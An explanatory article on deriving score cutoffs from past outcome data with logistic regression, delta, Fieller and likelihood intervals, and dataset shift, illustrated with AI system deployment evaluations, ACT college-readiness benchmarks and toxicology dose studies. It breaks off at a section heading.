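# Setting score cutoffs for AI systems from past outcome data when populations differ

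## What does it mean to set a cutoff from past outcomes?

A cutoff, which testing specialists call a cut score, is the test score at which a decision changes, such as whether a candidate passes, enters a course or receives a licence. One way to set it is to find out how earlier test takers fared afterwards and work out which score corresponded to a good enough chance of success. Colleges have placed students in courses this way for decades. In principle, the same procedure could set the evaluation score that an AI system needs before anyone deploys it, or the score at which its developer should hold it back.

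Suppose a company has used sixty AI systems to process invoices over several years. Before each system started, the company gave it the same evaluation, scored from 0 to 100, and then took it on whatever its score. After three months, an accountant recorded whether the system's work had been acceptable. About 50% of the systems that scored near 60 did acceptable work, compared with about 75% of those near 70 and 95% of those near 90. A smooth curve through these results passes 90% at a score of 82, so if the company wants a 90% chance that the next system will do acceptable work, it should set its cutoff at 82.

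The *score* is the number an evaluation gives a person or an AI system. The *outcome* is the later yes-or-no result that the score should predict, such as whether the student passed the course or the system did acceptable work. The *target probability*, here 90%, is the chance of the outcome that the decision maker requires or will tolerate. The *success curve* gives the fitted probability of the outcome at each score, and the *cutoff* is the score where the curve reaches the target probability.

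Even a yes-or-no outcome has to be defined. In *READY or Not*, a framework from the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take many measurements of an AI agent's run through an office task, such as whether the answer was right and whether the agent followed the required procedure. A rule fixed in advance converts these measurements into a 1 or a 0. The average of these 1s and 0s is the reliability, which has to meet a stated target on cases not used for tuning. However, the threshold they tune has a different purpose from the cutoff in the invoice case. In their hospital audit example, it determines which finished cases go to a clinician for review, not which system to release.

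### Log-odds and logistic regression

The usual way to draw the curve is logistic regression, which works with odds in place of probabilities. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1−*p*), so a 90% chance means odds of nine to one. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of that number: 0 at a probability of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. A straight line through probabilities would sooner or later run above 100% or below zero. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line can describe them over the whole range of scores:

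ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) = *a* + *b* × score

The intercept *a* sets the height of the line, and the slope *b* sets its steepness. In the invoice case, *a* is −6 and *b* is 0.1, so ten more points on the evaluation add 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of acceptable work by about 2.7. At a score of 82, the log-odds are −6 + 8.2 = 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 90%. Converting log-odds to probabilities turns the straight line into an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50% and flattens toward both ends.

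### Cutoffs set by judgement and by rank

Educators usually set cutoffs on academic tests without such a curve, by judging either the questions or the pupils, according to *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide by Zieky and Perie from the American test maker ETS. In the Angoff method, judges picture a person who is only just qualified, estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly, and add up the chances. In an example from Shepard's 1980 review of the field, *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, ten questions at 80% each give a passing score of 8. Shepard saw the method's subjectivity as a strength because judges can state what people ought to know, regardless of what they do know, and as a weakness because judges disagree with one another. Different methods also produce different cutoffs. In one comparison she reports from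 general surgery, two ways of judging content failed 23% and 46% of the same kind of candidates.

Judges can also classify people. Teachers name the pupils who have clearly mastered a subject and those who clearly have not, and the cutoff is set where it best separates the two groups' scores. This is similar to the invoice case, except that the yes or no is a teacher's opinion, not a later result. The method can fail badly, as it did on an eleventh-grade mathematics test in New Jersey, where the two groups overlapped so much that the resulting cutoff passed everybody. Shepard reports that this may have happened because the weakest pupils had already left school.

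A cutoff by rank admits a set share of candidates, such as the top tenth. It fixes how many candidates pass but not how good they are, so a score that passes in a weak year can fail in a strong one. Testers can reduce this problem by ranking candidates against a fixed reference group instead of against each other. Rank also tends to influence cutoffs that were meant to be independent of it. Shepard retells the story of a teacher examination in Georgia whose makers chose the least a teacher could know as the standard and then, to be safe, lowered it further. Too few teachers passed to fill the vacancies, so a new standard replaced it, set to pass closer to the number the state needed. Zieky and Perie go further and hold that all cutoffs ultimately depend on what people can do, which is why nobody would require a pupil in physical education to run a three-minute mile.

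The claim that a cutoff from past outcomes is more objective than these is flawed, according to *Best Practices for Setting Placement Cut Scores in Postsecondary Education* (Morgan, 2010), a paper from the College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test. Somebody still has to choose a probability from the list. Somebody also has to decide what counts as success, and Shepard makes the stronger point here, that the method translates an existing standard for the outcome into a score. In the invoice case, that standard is the accountant's line between acceptable and unacceptable work. If the outcome is a course grade, it depends partly on how strict each teacher was, yet the regression treats every C alike. Morgan would have experts set the first cutoff from the content of the test and use outcome data to check it afterwards. This requires judges who can picture a barely competent candidate,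 which is easier when the candidate is a nurse or a pupil than when it is an AI system that may do hard things well and easy things badly.

Ho (2012), in *Off Track*, raises a less obvious objection to this practice, which he calls "predictive standard setting", as when the testing company ACT ties a benchmark score to a 50% chance of a B. The cutoff depends on how well the test predicts as well as on how strict the requirement is. If success means finishing above the bottom 30% of students, and the target probability is 50%, Ho calculates that 77% of students clear the cutoff when the correlation between test and later result is 0.7, but 96% do when it is 0.3. This happens because a weak test predicts a result near the average for almost everyone, and the average student finishes above the bottom 30%. When the requirement is above the average, a weak test makes the cutoff harsher instead.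 Ho accepts that the prediction is correct, but he objects that people read a low cutoff as a lenient standard when it may only reflect a poor test. Interpreting such a cutoff therefore also requires knowing the slope of the curve that relates test scores to the probability of success.

### Two directions of use

The company releases a system that scores above the cutoff for useful work, but the developer restricts one that scores above the cutoff for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. For a dangerous ability, the outcome is a harm, such as the system carrying out a serious attack when a user asks for one, and the target probability is the highest that the decision maker will tolerate.

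The target probability depends on how much harm each of two mistakes does. As Zieky and Perie explain, moving a cutoff to reduce one kind of error always increases the other. In some cases the worse error is obvious, as when licensing a pilot who should have failed does more harm than failing one who should have passed. In the invoice case the mistakes are releasing a bad system and turning away a good one. If *p* is the chance of acceptable work, releasing has an expected cost of (1−*p*) times the cost of a bad release, and refusing has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of losing a good system. When a bad release costs nine times as much as losing a good system, the expected costs are equal at *p* = 90%. A company that thinks the ratio is nineteen to one should require 95%, which raises its cutoff from 82 to just over 89.

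Suppose, for simplicity, that an evaluation of dangerous ability has a curve with the same intercept and slope. A developer that tolerates a 10% chance of the harmful outcome restricts systems that score above 38, and one that tolerates 1% restricts those above 14. Being more cautious therefore means setting a lower cutoff for dangerous ability but a higher one for useful work. Errors in the curve also have opposite effects in the two cases. If the curve overestimates the probability of the outcome, the company releases systems that do poor work, while the developer only restricts some harmless systems. If the curve underestimates it, the developer fails to restrict some dangerous systems.

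*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) formalizes the cautious rule by permitting deployment only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no greater than 1/*L*, where *L* is the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay. When *L* is 100, the highest permitted probability that the model is unsafe is about 1%. The rule concerns the strength of the evidence after tests that found no failure and doesn't set a score cutoff, but it gives an idea of how much testing caution requires. The regulator in the paper's example, who starts from even odds, needs a sample of at least 915 if the harm occurs at a rate of one in a hundred, and at least 92,097 if the rate is one in ten thousand.

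Few decision makers can confidently state their ratio. Shepard expected them to know which error they considered more serious, but not whether it was 1.5 or three times as serious, so she advised them to try several ratios and see how the passing rate changed. Legislators have also left the number open. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not define it. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that defined it, and they consider the acceptance threshold a value choice that technical standards are unlikely to settle. AI developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require new safeguards, rather than risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity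 of harm.

### When the new cases differ from the old

The *source population* is the set of cases that supplied the past data, and the *target population* is the set of cases the cutoff will apply to. For the company, the source population is its sixty past systems working on their invoices, and the target population is whatever it tests next year. The cutoff of 82 keeps its meaning if systems that score 82 next year still have a 90% chance of doing acceptable work. A curve has good *calibration* if its predicted probabilities match the observed rates. A curve with good calibration in the source population can still be poorly calibrated in the target population.

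Statisticians describe both populations by the joint distribution of inputs and results. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses a form of this description that lets the result vary at any given input, whereas much of the earlier theory assumed one fixed result for each input. This form suits cutoffs because two systems with a score of 82 can turn out differently, and the curve can be drawn only because results vary in this way.

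In *covariate shift*, the mix of scores changes but the probability of the outcome at each score stays the same. For example, a college may start to admit more applicants with low scores, while students who score 60 still pass the course as often as before. The overall pass rate falls, but the cutoff stays the same. Predictions can still be unreliable at scores where the old data were sparse. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the training data included no cartoons. Similarly, a curve fitted to scores between 50 and 85 is unreliable at 98.

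In *label shift*, the overall rate of the outcome changes while the distribution of scores within successes and within failures stays the same. Suppose a doctor uses a thermometer to test for influenza, and 80% of patients with influenza have a fever, as do 10% of the others. In an ordinary week, 5% of all patients have influenza, and a patient with a fever has about a 30% probability of having it. In an epidemic, 30% of all patients have influenza, and the probability for a patient with a fever rises to about 77%. The cutoff therefore changes, even though fever is as common as before among patients with influenza and among those without it.

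*Conditional shift*, which many authors call concept shift, means that the probability of the outcome at a given score changes. For example, if the teachers of a course begin to mark more strictly, students with the same scores as last year's will pass less often. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions the extreme case, in which the yes and no labels are swapped while the inputs stay the same.

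Label shift also changes the probability at a given score, as the influenza example shows, so the two kinds of shift overlap. The distribution of scores among successes and among failures distinguishes them. The table follows the scheme in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023).

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of scores | changes | usually changes | may stay the same |
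| Overall rate of the outcome | may change | changes | usually changes |
| Spread of scores within successes and within failures | changes | stays the same | changes |
| Probability of the outcome at a given score | stays the same | changes | changes |

The same work ranks conditional shift as the hardest of these to deal with, because the relation between input and result can change in any way and no method can handle every possible change. The direction of causation gives some guidance about which shift to expect. *Dive into Deep Learning* treats covariate shift as the natural assumption where the input causes the result. With influenza, the result causes the reading, which suits label shift. An evaluation score fits neither pattern well, because neither the score nor good work causes the other. More plausibly, the system's ability causes both. Assuming covariate or label shift for AI systems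 therefore requires an argument.

### What can differ for AI systems

The systems can differ. The company's sixty may have come from two developers and next year's from a third, which trained its model on tasks much like those in the evaluation. A score of 82 would then no longer indicate the same ability. The past record may also consist mainly of systems the company accepted. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that employers see job performance mainly for the people they hired. If the company in the example had rejected every system that scored below 70, it would not know how those systems would have performed. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*.

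The tasks can differ too. Next year's invoices may be handwritten or in another language, or the company may want to use the same cutoff for insurance claims. The tools and prompts around the system can also change. A model may do acceptable work when it can look up past orders in the ledger but not without that access, even if nobody repeats the evaluation and its recorded score stays at 82. Chatrath and colleagues therefore specify the tools, data connections and human oversight together with the agent, and report reliability for the whole arrangement.

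Outcomes also depend on who uses the system and under what conditions. Clerks who check every entry will catch errors that a hurried office lets through. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, give the example of self-driving cars. Companies that tested these cars in California reported how often the automation disengaged, but they chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so the rate depended on the roads as well as the car. They argue that the users, environments and conditions under which a system was measured are part of the claim about its performance, and that extending the claim to other conditions takes further evidence.

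## How is the cutoff calculated, and how uncertain is it?

The company found its cutoff of 82 by reading the fitted curve backwards, from a probability to a score. Setting *a* + *b* × score equal to the log-odds of the target probability *p* and solving for the score gives:

cutoff = (ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) − *a*) / *b*

At a target of 50%, the log-odds are 0, so the cutoff is −*a*/*b*, or 60 in the invoice case. A target of 90% has log-odds of 2.2, which raises the cutoff by 2.2/0.1 = 22 points, to 82.

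Allen (2013), in *Updating the ACT College Readiness Benchmarks*, related scores on ACT's mathematics test, which run from 1 to 36, to the grades of about 70,000 students in College Algebra, a common first-year course. With success defined as a B or better, the intercept at a typical college was −4.518 and the slope was 0.204, which puts the cutoff at 22.1 for a 50% chance of success, 28.9 for 80% and 32.9 for 90%. If a C also counts as success, the intercept is −2.475 and the slope is 0.157, and the 90% cutoff falls to 29.8.

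A 95% chance of a B would require a score of 36.6, which is above the test's maximum of 36. A student who scores 36 has about a 94% chance. For some target probabilities, then, no cutoff on a given test is high enough.

### Why high targets are harder to locate

Because the curve flattens toward the top, each extra point of score adds less to the probability there. In College Algebra, one more point on the test raises the chance of a B by about five percentage points near 50% and by less than two near 90%. Small errors in the curve therefore move the cutoff further at high targets. If the true chance of a B is three percentage points lower than the curve shows, the correct cutoff is 0.6 points higher for a 50% target and 1.9 points higher for a 90% target.

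Data are also sparse at high scores. Only 6.4% of Allen's College Algebra students had a Composite score (the average of ACT's four tests) of 28 or more. He suggests that strong students often take honours courses instead or have already earned the credit in high school. The cutoff of 32.9 therefore depends mostly on students who scored ten points lower, and on the assumption that the log-odds keep rising linearly at higher scores.

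### The standard error of a cutoff

The intercept and slope are estimates from a limited sample, so each has a standard error, which is the typical size of its sampling error. The delta method works out how these errors affect the cutoff. If the estimated intercept is too high by a small amount, the cutoff is too low by that amount divided by *b*. If the slope is too high by a small amount, the cutoff is too low by that amount times *x*/*b*, where *x* is the cutoff itself. Combining the two gives:

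variance of the cutoff ≈ [Var(*a*) + *x*² Var(*b*) + 2*x* Cov(*a*, *b*)] / *b*²

Var(*a*) and Var(*b*) are the squared standard errors of the intercept and slope, and the covariance Cov(*a*, *b*) measures how much their errors vary together. The standard error of the cutoff is the square root of the whole expression. Varadhan (2005), in *Fieller's Conf Limits and EC50's*, a post to a statistics mailing list, points out that the formula works for any target probability and for curves other than the logistic.

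Allen's standard errors are 0.164 for the intercept and 0.007 for the slope. If the covariance between the two estimates were zero, the 50% cutoff would have a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% interval of about 20 to 24. ACT's own interval is much narrower, at 21.8 to 22.7 (Allen, 2016, *Subgroup Representation and Validity in ACT College Readiness Benchmark Development Samples*), which implies a standard error of about 0.23.

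The covariance matters because the errors in the slope and intercept largely cancel at scores in the middle of the data. The intercept is the log-odds at a score of 0, far below almost every student's score. A slightly steeper line can fit the same students only if it starts lower at 0, so when the estimated slope is too high, the estimated intercept is nearly always too low. The correlation between the two errors is about −0.96, calculated from ACT's rounded published figures. Anyone who publishes a curve for others to use should therefore also publish the covariance.

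*Comparing lethal dose ratios using probit regression with arbitrary slopes* contains an equivalent formula that makes this easier to see. It concerns probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression that uses the normal distribution, but the logistic version has the same form:

standard error = (1/*b*) × √[Var(height at the centre) + (cutoff − centre)² × Var(*b*)]

The centre is a weighted average of the scores in the data, and the height is the fitted log-odds at that score. Changing the slope rotates the line around this point, so an error in the slope has little effect on the fitted log-odds near the centre and more effect further away. The standard errors in the table for College Algebra follow from Allen's figures and the covariance implied by ACT's interval.

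| Target probability of a B | Cutoff | Approximate standard error | Extra score needed to raise the target by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 28.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 32.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 36.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

These errors are small because the sample is large, at 70,000 students. The interval for the 50% cutoff is 2.2 points wide for the 3,052 students in the sample who reported a disability, but only 1.5 points wide for the 1,311 whose home language was not English. The larger group has the wider interval partly because its curve is flatter, and dividing by a smaller slope widens the interval. Its cutoff, 25.6, is probably also further from the middle of its scores, which widens the interval more.

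The company has only sixty systems. Suppose they scored 40, 41, 42 and so on up to 99. The delta method then gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for the 50% cutoff and 6 points for the 90% cutoff. The 95% interval for the 90% cutoff of 82 runs from about 70 to 94, where the fitted chances of acceptable work are 73% and 97%.

### Intervals when the slope is poorly known

The statistics of such intervals developed in toxicology. Researchers used to look for the smallest dose of a poison that would kill, but animals differ in how much they can survive, so the answer depended on which animals were in the experiment. In 1927 J. W. Trevan replaced this smallest dose with the median lethal dose, or LD50, which kills half the exposed population. *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine* describes this as a move from the minimal dose to the central tendency of the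 group. The LD50 is the same quantity as a 50% cutoff, with dose in place of score and death in place of success.

The delta method assumes that errors in the cutoff are symmetrical, which is a poor approximation when the slope is uncertain. Fieller's method, which the statistician E. C. Fieller described in a 1944 paper on biological assay, does not make this assumption. For each possible score, it tests whether the fitted log-odds differ significantly from the target log-odds. The 95% interval contains every score where the difference is less than 1.96 standard errors.

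In this test, as scores move away from the data, the fitted line gets further from the target and the standard error of its height grows. If the slope is well known, the distance to the target outgrows the standard error and the interval ends. If the slope might be zero, the standard error can grow as fast as the distance, so even the most extreme scores remain possible. Which case applies depends on *g*, which is (1.96 × standard error of the slope / slope)². R Documentation's *fieller {qra}*, a manual page for statistical software, explains that the interval widens as *g* approaches 1 and has no limits once *g* is 1 or more.

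For College Algebra, *g* is below 0.01, and Fieller's interval is almost the same as the delta interval. For the sixty invoice systems, *g* is about 0.26, and Fieller's interval for the 90% cutoff runs from about 73 to 104, which is past the top of the evaluation's scale. The company therefore cannot rule out that even the highest possible score gives less than a 90% chance of acceptable work.

*Fiducial Generalized Confidence Interval for Median Lethal Dose (LD50)* (E, Hannig and Iyer, 2009) works through small experiments that show how abruptly an interval can fail. Each experiment has five doses, from −2 to 2 on a logarithmic scale, with five animals at each dose.

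| Deaths at the five doses | Estimated LD50 | Delta method | Fieller | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | −0.61 | −1.66 to 0.44 | −3.36 to 0.75 | −2.63 to 0.49 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 4 | −0.46 | −1.86 to 0.95 | unbounded | −11.59 to 1.65 |
| 2, 2, 4, 3, 5 | −1.02 | −2.49 to 0.45 | below 0.59 or above 62.76 | −12.34 to 0.33 |
| 0, 0, 4, 5, 5 | none | none | none | −0.70 to 0.11 |

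The top two rows differ by one death at the highest dose, and one fewer death is enough to expand Fieller's interval to the entire line. The delta interval hardly changes. It looks more useful, but it doesn't show that the data barely establish any relation between dose and death. Some statisticians think the experimenter should collect more data in such a case instead of reporting an LD50.

The last column uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results under a given curve. For each possible cutoff, the analyst finds the best-fitting curve that passes through the target there and compares its fit with that of the best curve overall. The 95% interval contains every cutoff for which the logarithm of the likelihood is no more than 1.92 below that of the best curve overall. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) generally prefers this method to the delta method because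 the share of intervals that contain the true value tends to be closer to the stated percentage, according to EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012).

The bootstrap estimates the interval by resampling instead of using a formula. The company draws sixty systems at random with replacement from the original sixty, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It fits the curve to them, calculates the cutoff, and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the cutoffs form the interval. This method doesn't assume symmetry, but with few cases some draws will produce an almost flat curve or none at all. In *Confidence interval for a ratio of parameters*, Guillot (2017) notes that the delta and Fieller methods need only summary figures, whereas some of the others need the individual records. He also warns that an interval's actual coverage, the share of repeated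 samples in which it contains the true value, may differ from the stated 95%.

E and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments in each of eighteen settings to measure coverage, which is how often a method's interval contains the true LD50. When they left out the experiments in which a standard method failed, the delta intervals were the shortest and sometimes contained the true LD50 too rarely, while Fieller's were the longest and contained it more often than necessary. But failures were common in small experiments. In a design with six doses and six animals at each, 260 of the 1,000 data sets had no usable slope estimate, compared with 4 when there were twenty animals at each dose. Their method simulates the random draws that could have produced the data and keeps the lines that are consistent with them. It gave a finite interval every time, with coverage near 95% even in most of the difficult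 cases. A sample of sixty AI systems is closer in size to these experiments than to ACT's 70,000 students, so the likelihood or Fieller interval is a better choice than the delta interval for a company that publishes a cutoff from so few systems.

### One-sided limits and the benchmark dose

If the company sets its cutoff at the point estimate of 82, there is roughly an even chance that the score it needs is higher. A cautious company can use the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 5% chance that the cutoff is too low, the harmful error, but doesn't guard against a cutoff that is too high. This raises the cutoff to about 92 with the delta method and 98 with Fieller's method.

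When the score measures a dangerous ability, the cautious cutoff is the lower confidence limit. If a developer tolerates a 10% chance of harm, and the curve and spread of scores are the same as before, the estimated cutoff is 38. The one-sided lower limit is about 26 by the delta method and 18 by Fieller's method. Both limits are far below the lowest score in the data, so they depend heavily on the shape of the curve.

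Chemical regulators have an established procedure for this problem. They used to rely on the highest dose at which a study found no statistically significant harm. This rewarded poor studies, because small studies are more likely to miss harm. According to the EPA, when none of ten animals falls ill at a dose, the true rate of illness may still be as high as 31%, and with fifty animals it may be as high as 7%. In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed the benchmark dose. To calculate it, the analyst fits a curve relating dose to harm, chooses a level of harm, such as an extra risk of 10%, and finds the dose that produces it. Extra risk is the share of animals the chemical makes ill among those that would otherwise have stayed well. If 2% fall ill without the chemical, an extra risk of 10% means that 11.8% fall ill in total.

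EPA then takes the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval around the benchmark dose as its starting point for a safe limit. A larger or better-designed study gives a narrower interval and therefore a higher permitted dose, so the manufacturer has an incentive to gather more data. For comparing chemicals with each other, EPA instead recommends the central estimate, because the lower end would make a poorly studied chemical look more toxic than it is. The European Food Safety Authority also starts from the lower bound. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) also recommends reporting the ratio of the upper bound to the lower one, to show how uncertain the estimate is.

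A one-sided limit gives a stricter cutoff than expected costs alone would justify. If the company averages the chance of acceptable work over all the curves consistent with its data, that chance is about 89% at a score of 82 and reaches 90% at a score of about 84. A company that only wants to minimize its expected cost could set its cutoff at about 84. The stricter limit suits a company that worries about the worst plausible curve, because one mistaken cutoff affects every later system.

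Neither number covers differences between the source and target populations. EPA warns that its intervals do not account for differences between laboratory animals and people, and it lowers the permitted dose further to allow for them.

### The shape of the curve

All of these calculations assume that the log-odds rise in a straight line with the score. In the middle of the data, this assumption is easy to check and small errors in it often matter little, but at the extremes the cutoff can depend heavily on it. For example, a probit curve that nearly coincides with the company's logistic curve between 10% and 90% gives the same cutoffs, 38 at 10% and 82 at 90%. But for a developer that tolerates only a 1% chance of harm, the logistic curve puts the cutoff at 14 and the probit curve puts it at about 20, and data from sixty systems could never show which is correct.

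EPA describes the same problem in animal studies where even the lowest dose harmed a larger share of animals than the chosen level. The benchmark dose then "depends solely on the model selected", and tests of fit can't help choose a model because the models differ only where there are no data. EPA advises collecting data there. When there are data near the chosen level, EPA has analysts fit several models and discard those that fit poorly. If the remaining models give similar lower limits on the benchmark dose, analysts use the model with the best value of Akaike's information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. If the limits are far apart, they may take the lowest to be cautious. More and colleagues prefer to average over the models, giving more weight to those the data support better.

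Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve shape, only that the chance of success never falls as the score rises. Suppose four equally large groups of systems, with scores near 60, 70, 80 and 90, have success rates of 50%, 75%, 70% and 95%. Because the rate falls between the second and third groups, the method replaces both rates with their average, 72.5%, and leaves the others unchanged. The fitted rate rises in steps and passes 90% somewhere between scores of 80 and 90, but the data don't determine where. The method also gives no estimate for scores above the highest one observed, which limits its use but guards against extrapolation.

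A spline joins several short curves smoothly at chosen scores, so it can follow a bend that a logistic curve would miss. However, each extra piece requires more data. An unrestricted spline can also dip where the true curve rises, and may then reach the target at more than one score.

With sixty cases, the logistic curve is usually the better choice, because a flexible curve would mostly fit chance variation. With thousands of cases, the company should also fit an isotonic curve or a spline as a check. If the two curves differ near the cutoff, the logistic cutoff is unreliable, however narrow its interval is. This can happen when extreme observations far from the target bend the fitted curve near it. For this reason, EPA allows analysts to leave out the highest doses when no available curve fits, as long as they report results with and without them.

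### Perfect separation and regularization

Logistic regression can also fail when a test predicts too well. Suppose every system that scored below 70 did poor work and every system that scored above 75 did acceptable work. Statisticians call this perfect separation. A steeper curve always fits such data better, so there is no best slope, and the software either stops with a warning or reports an enormous slope and standard error. The last row of the table of experiments comes close to perfect separation, because only one dose killed some animals but not all.

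The data still place the change from failure to success between 70 and 75, but they cannot distinguish a 50% cutoff from a 90% cutoff within that gap. The likelihood interval remains usable, and results from a few systems that score between 70 and 75 would help most.

Regularization is the usual remedy when more data are not available. The analyst subtracts from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows with the size of the slope, which keeps the estimated slope finite. A Bayesian analysis has a similar effect when its prior distribution, which describes what the analyst believed before seeing the data, makes very steep slopes improbable. For benchmark doses, More and colleagues recommend such priors and explain how to build them from earlier knowledge.

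The penalty flattens the curve, which moves the cutoffs apart. If it reduces the slope in the invoice case from 0.1 to 0.08 and leaves the 50% point at 60, the 90% cutoff rises from 82 to about 87, and the 10% cutoff falls from 38 to about 33. The bias is therefore cautious for useful work with a high target and for dangerous ability with a low one. The size of the bias depends on the penalty's strength, which the company should report with the cutoff.

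### Many results from one college or one model

The standard formulas treat each result as independent evidence, but students at one college share teachers and marking standards, and AI systems built on one model share its weaknesses. If sixty systems consist of ten versions of each of six models, a failure in one version makes failures in the other nine more likely. If the correlation between versions of the same model is 0.3, the sixty results provide only about as much information about the overall success rate as sixteen independent ones. The company would learn more about one model by running it on another thousand invoices, but little about the next model.

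Toxicologists have the same problem with litters. When they give a chemical to pregnant animals, offspring of the same mother tend to respond alike, so EPA treats the mother, rather than each offspring, as the unit of the experiment. Analysts can model this similarity directly or correct the standard errors for it afterwards. With the bootstrap, the simplest remedy is to draw whole litters, colleges or models at random instead of single cases.

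Allen used a hierarchical model, in which each college has its own intercept and slope, and these vary around averages of −4.518 and 0.204. The interval of 21.8 to 22.7 therefore applies to a typical college, and cutoffs at individual colleges vary much more. A quarter of colleges had a 50% cutoff of 21 or lower, and a quarter had one of 24 or higher, so Allen advises colleges to treat ACT's figure as a first estimate and to study their own students.

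For an AI system from a new developer, the spread between groups matters more than the error in the average, and it also changes the cutoff. Suppose the company buys equally from two developers, and at any given score the log-odds of acceptable work are one unit above the company's line for one developer and one unit below it for the other. At a score of 82, their systems have a 96% and a 77% chance of doing acceptable work. The average is 86%, but the company's line gives 90%. If the company doesn't know which of the two will supply its next system, it needs a cutoff above 82 to reach 90%. With only two developers in its records, it has almost no evidence of how far a third might differ.

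## How do testing bodies choose the target and the cutoff?

ACT has documented its choice of target more fully than any other testing body. In *Using ACT Assessment Scores to Set Benchmarks for College Readiness*, Allen and Sconing (2005) defined a benchmark as the score at which a student has a 50% chance of earning a B or better in a common first-year course at a typical college. Allen recalculated the benchmarks in 2013 with data from newer students, and ACT still uses the results.

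### From grades to a benchmark

ACT gets its outcome data from colleges that send it their students' grades. Allen matched the grades to each student's last ACT test and paired every course with the test closest to it in content. Students with grades in several social science courses would have counted more than once, so he picked one of their grades at random. He counted students who withdrew from a course as unsuccessful.

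He left out any college's year group that had ten or fewer students in a course. He also left out groups in which fewer than 20% or at least 80% of students earned a B, because such a group may have no score at which the chance of earning a B is 50%. Across the four courses, 214 colleges remained.

| Course | ACT test | Colleges | Students | Earned a B or better | Benchmark | Chance of a C or better at the benchmark |
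|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Composition I | English | 136 | 97,000 | 59% | 18 | 79% |
| College Algebra | Mathematics | 125 | 70,000 | 49% | 22 | 73% |
| Social science | Reading | 129 | 131,000 | 53% | 22 | 74% |
| Biology | Science | 90 | 42,000 | 47% | 23 | 77% |

These colleges were not a random sample. Most were public, and many were in the Midwest and the south-central states. Only 11% of the English Composition students attended a more selective four-year college, compared with 40% of all college students who had taken the ACT. Allen corrected for these differences in two stages. In the first, he weighted the students so that their test scores, high school grades and ethnic backgrounds matched those of ACT-tested high school graduates, and fitted the hierarchical logistic regression to the weighted data.

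A hierarchical model pulls the estimates for a college with few students toward the average of all colleges, so even a group of eleven students can contribute. For each college, Allen calculated the score with a 50% chance of a B and rounded it up. With an intercept of −4.10 and a slope of 0.20, that score is 20.5, which rounds up to 21.

He then weighted the colleges by type, which in English Composition multiplied the weight of the more selective colleges by about 3.6. The benchmark is the weighted median of the college cutoffs. To find it, he ordered the colleges by cutoff and added up their weights until he reached half the total.

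The weights make the sample resemble the nation in the characteristics that ACT recorded, but they can't correct for other differences, such as stricter marking at colleges that sent no grades.

ACT has since changed the test but not the benchmarks. The Utah State Board of Education's *Enhanced ACT 2025-2026 Updates At-a-Glance* (2026) lists fewer questions, a shorter test and four answer choices instead of five in mathematics, and states that the scale and benchmarks remain the same. Keeping the benchmarks assumes that a student who scores 22 on the new test is as likely to earn a B as one who scored 22 on the old test. Confirming this requires college grades from students who took the new test.

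*MAP College Readiness Benchmarks* (2020), a research brief from the test maker NWEA, points out that a test at the end of high school comes too late for weak students to catch up. For that reason, ACT also set benchmarks for younger pupils, with success defined as later reaching the ACT benchmark. An eighth-grader with a 17 in mathematics on ACT's Explore test had a 50% chance of later scoring at least 22 on the ACT. The curve relating Explore scores to this chance had a slope of 0.735, compared with 0.204 for the curve from ACT scores to algebra grades, so test scores predicted later test scores far better than they predicted grades. An AI developer could similarly link a new evaluation to an old one whose cutoff came from real outcomes, but the new cutoff would include the old one's errors, however close the link.

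### Why a 50% chance of a B?

Allen gives three reasons for defining success as a B or better. Grades of D and F are uncommon, so a curve for a C or better would be less precise. People tend to regard an A or a B as a success and a C as just getting by. Students who average a B or better in their first year are also much more likely to graduate. At four-year colleges, 64% of them earned a bachelor's degree within six years, compared with 27% of the others.

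The argument about precision is only partly right. In College Algebra, more than a quarter of students finished below a C or withdrew, and the standard errors of the intercept and slope are nearly the same whether success is defined as a B or a C. The two definitions differ in where they put the cutoff. On Allen's curves, a 50% chance of a C corresponds to a score of about 16 in College Algebra and about 4.5 in English Composition, far below almost all the students' scores in the data. Defining success as a B puts the 50% point where many students scored.

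Allen gives two reasons for the 50% target. It produces the most correct placements, and it means that even the weakest student above the cutoff has a 50% chance of a B, which he considers a reasonable degree of confidence. But a 50% target produces the most correct placements for any definition of success. If a C counted as success, the most accurate cutoff in mathematics would be 16 instead of 22. Accuracy therefore justifies a benchmark of 22 only after someone has decided that a C is not good enough.

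### The loss ratio

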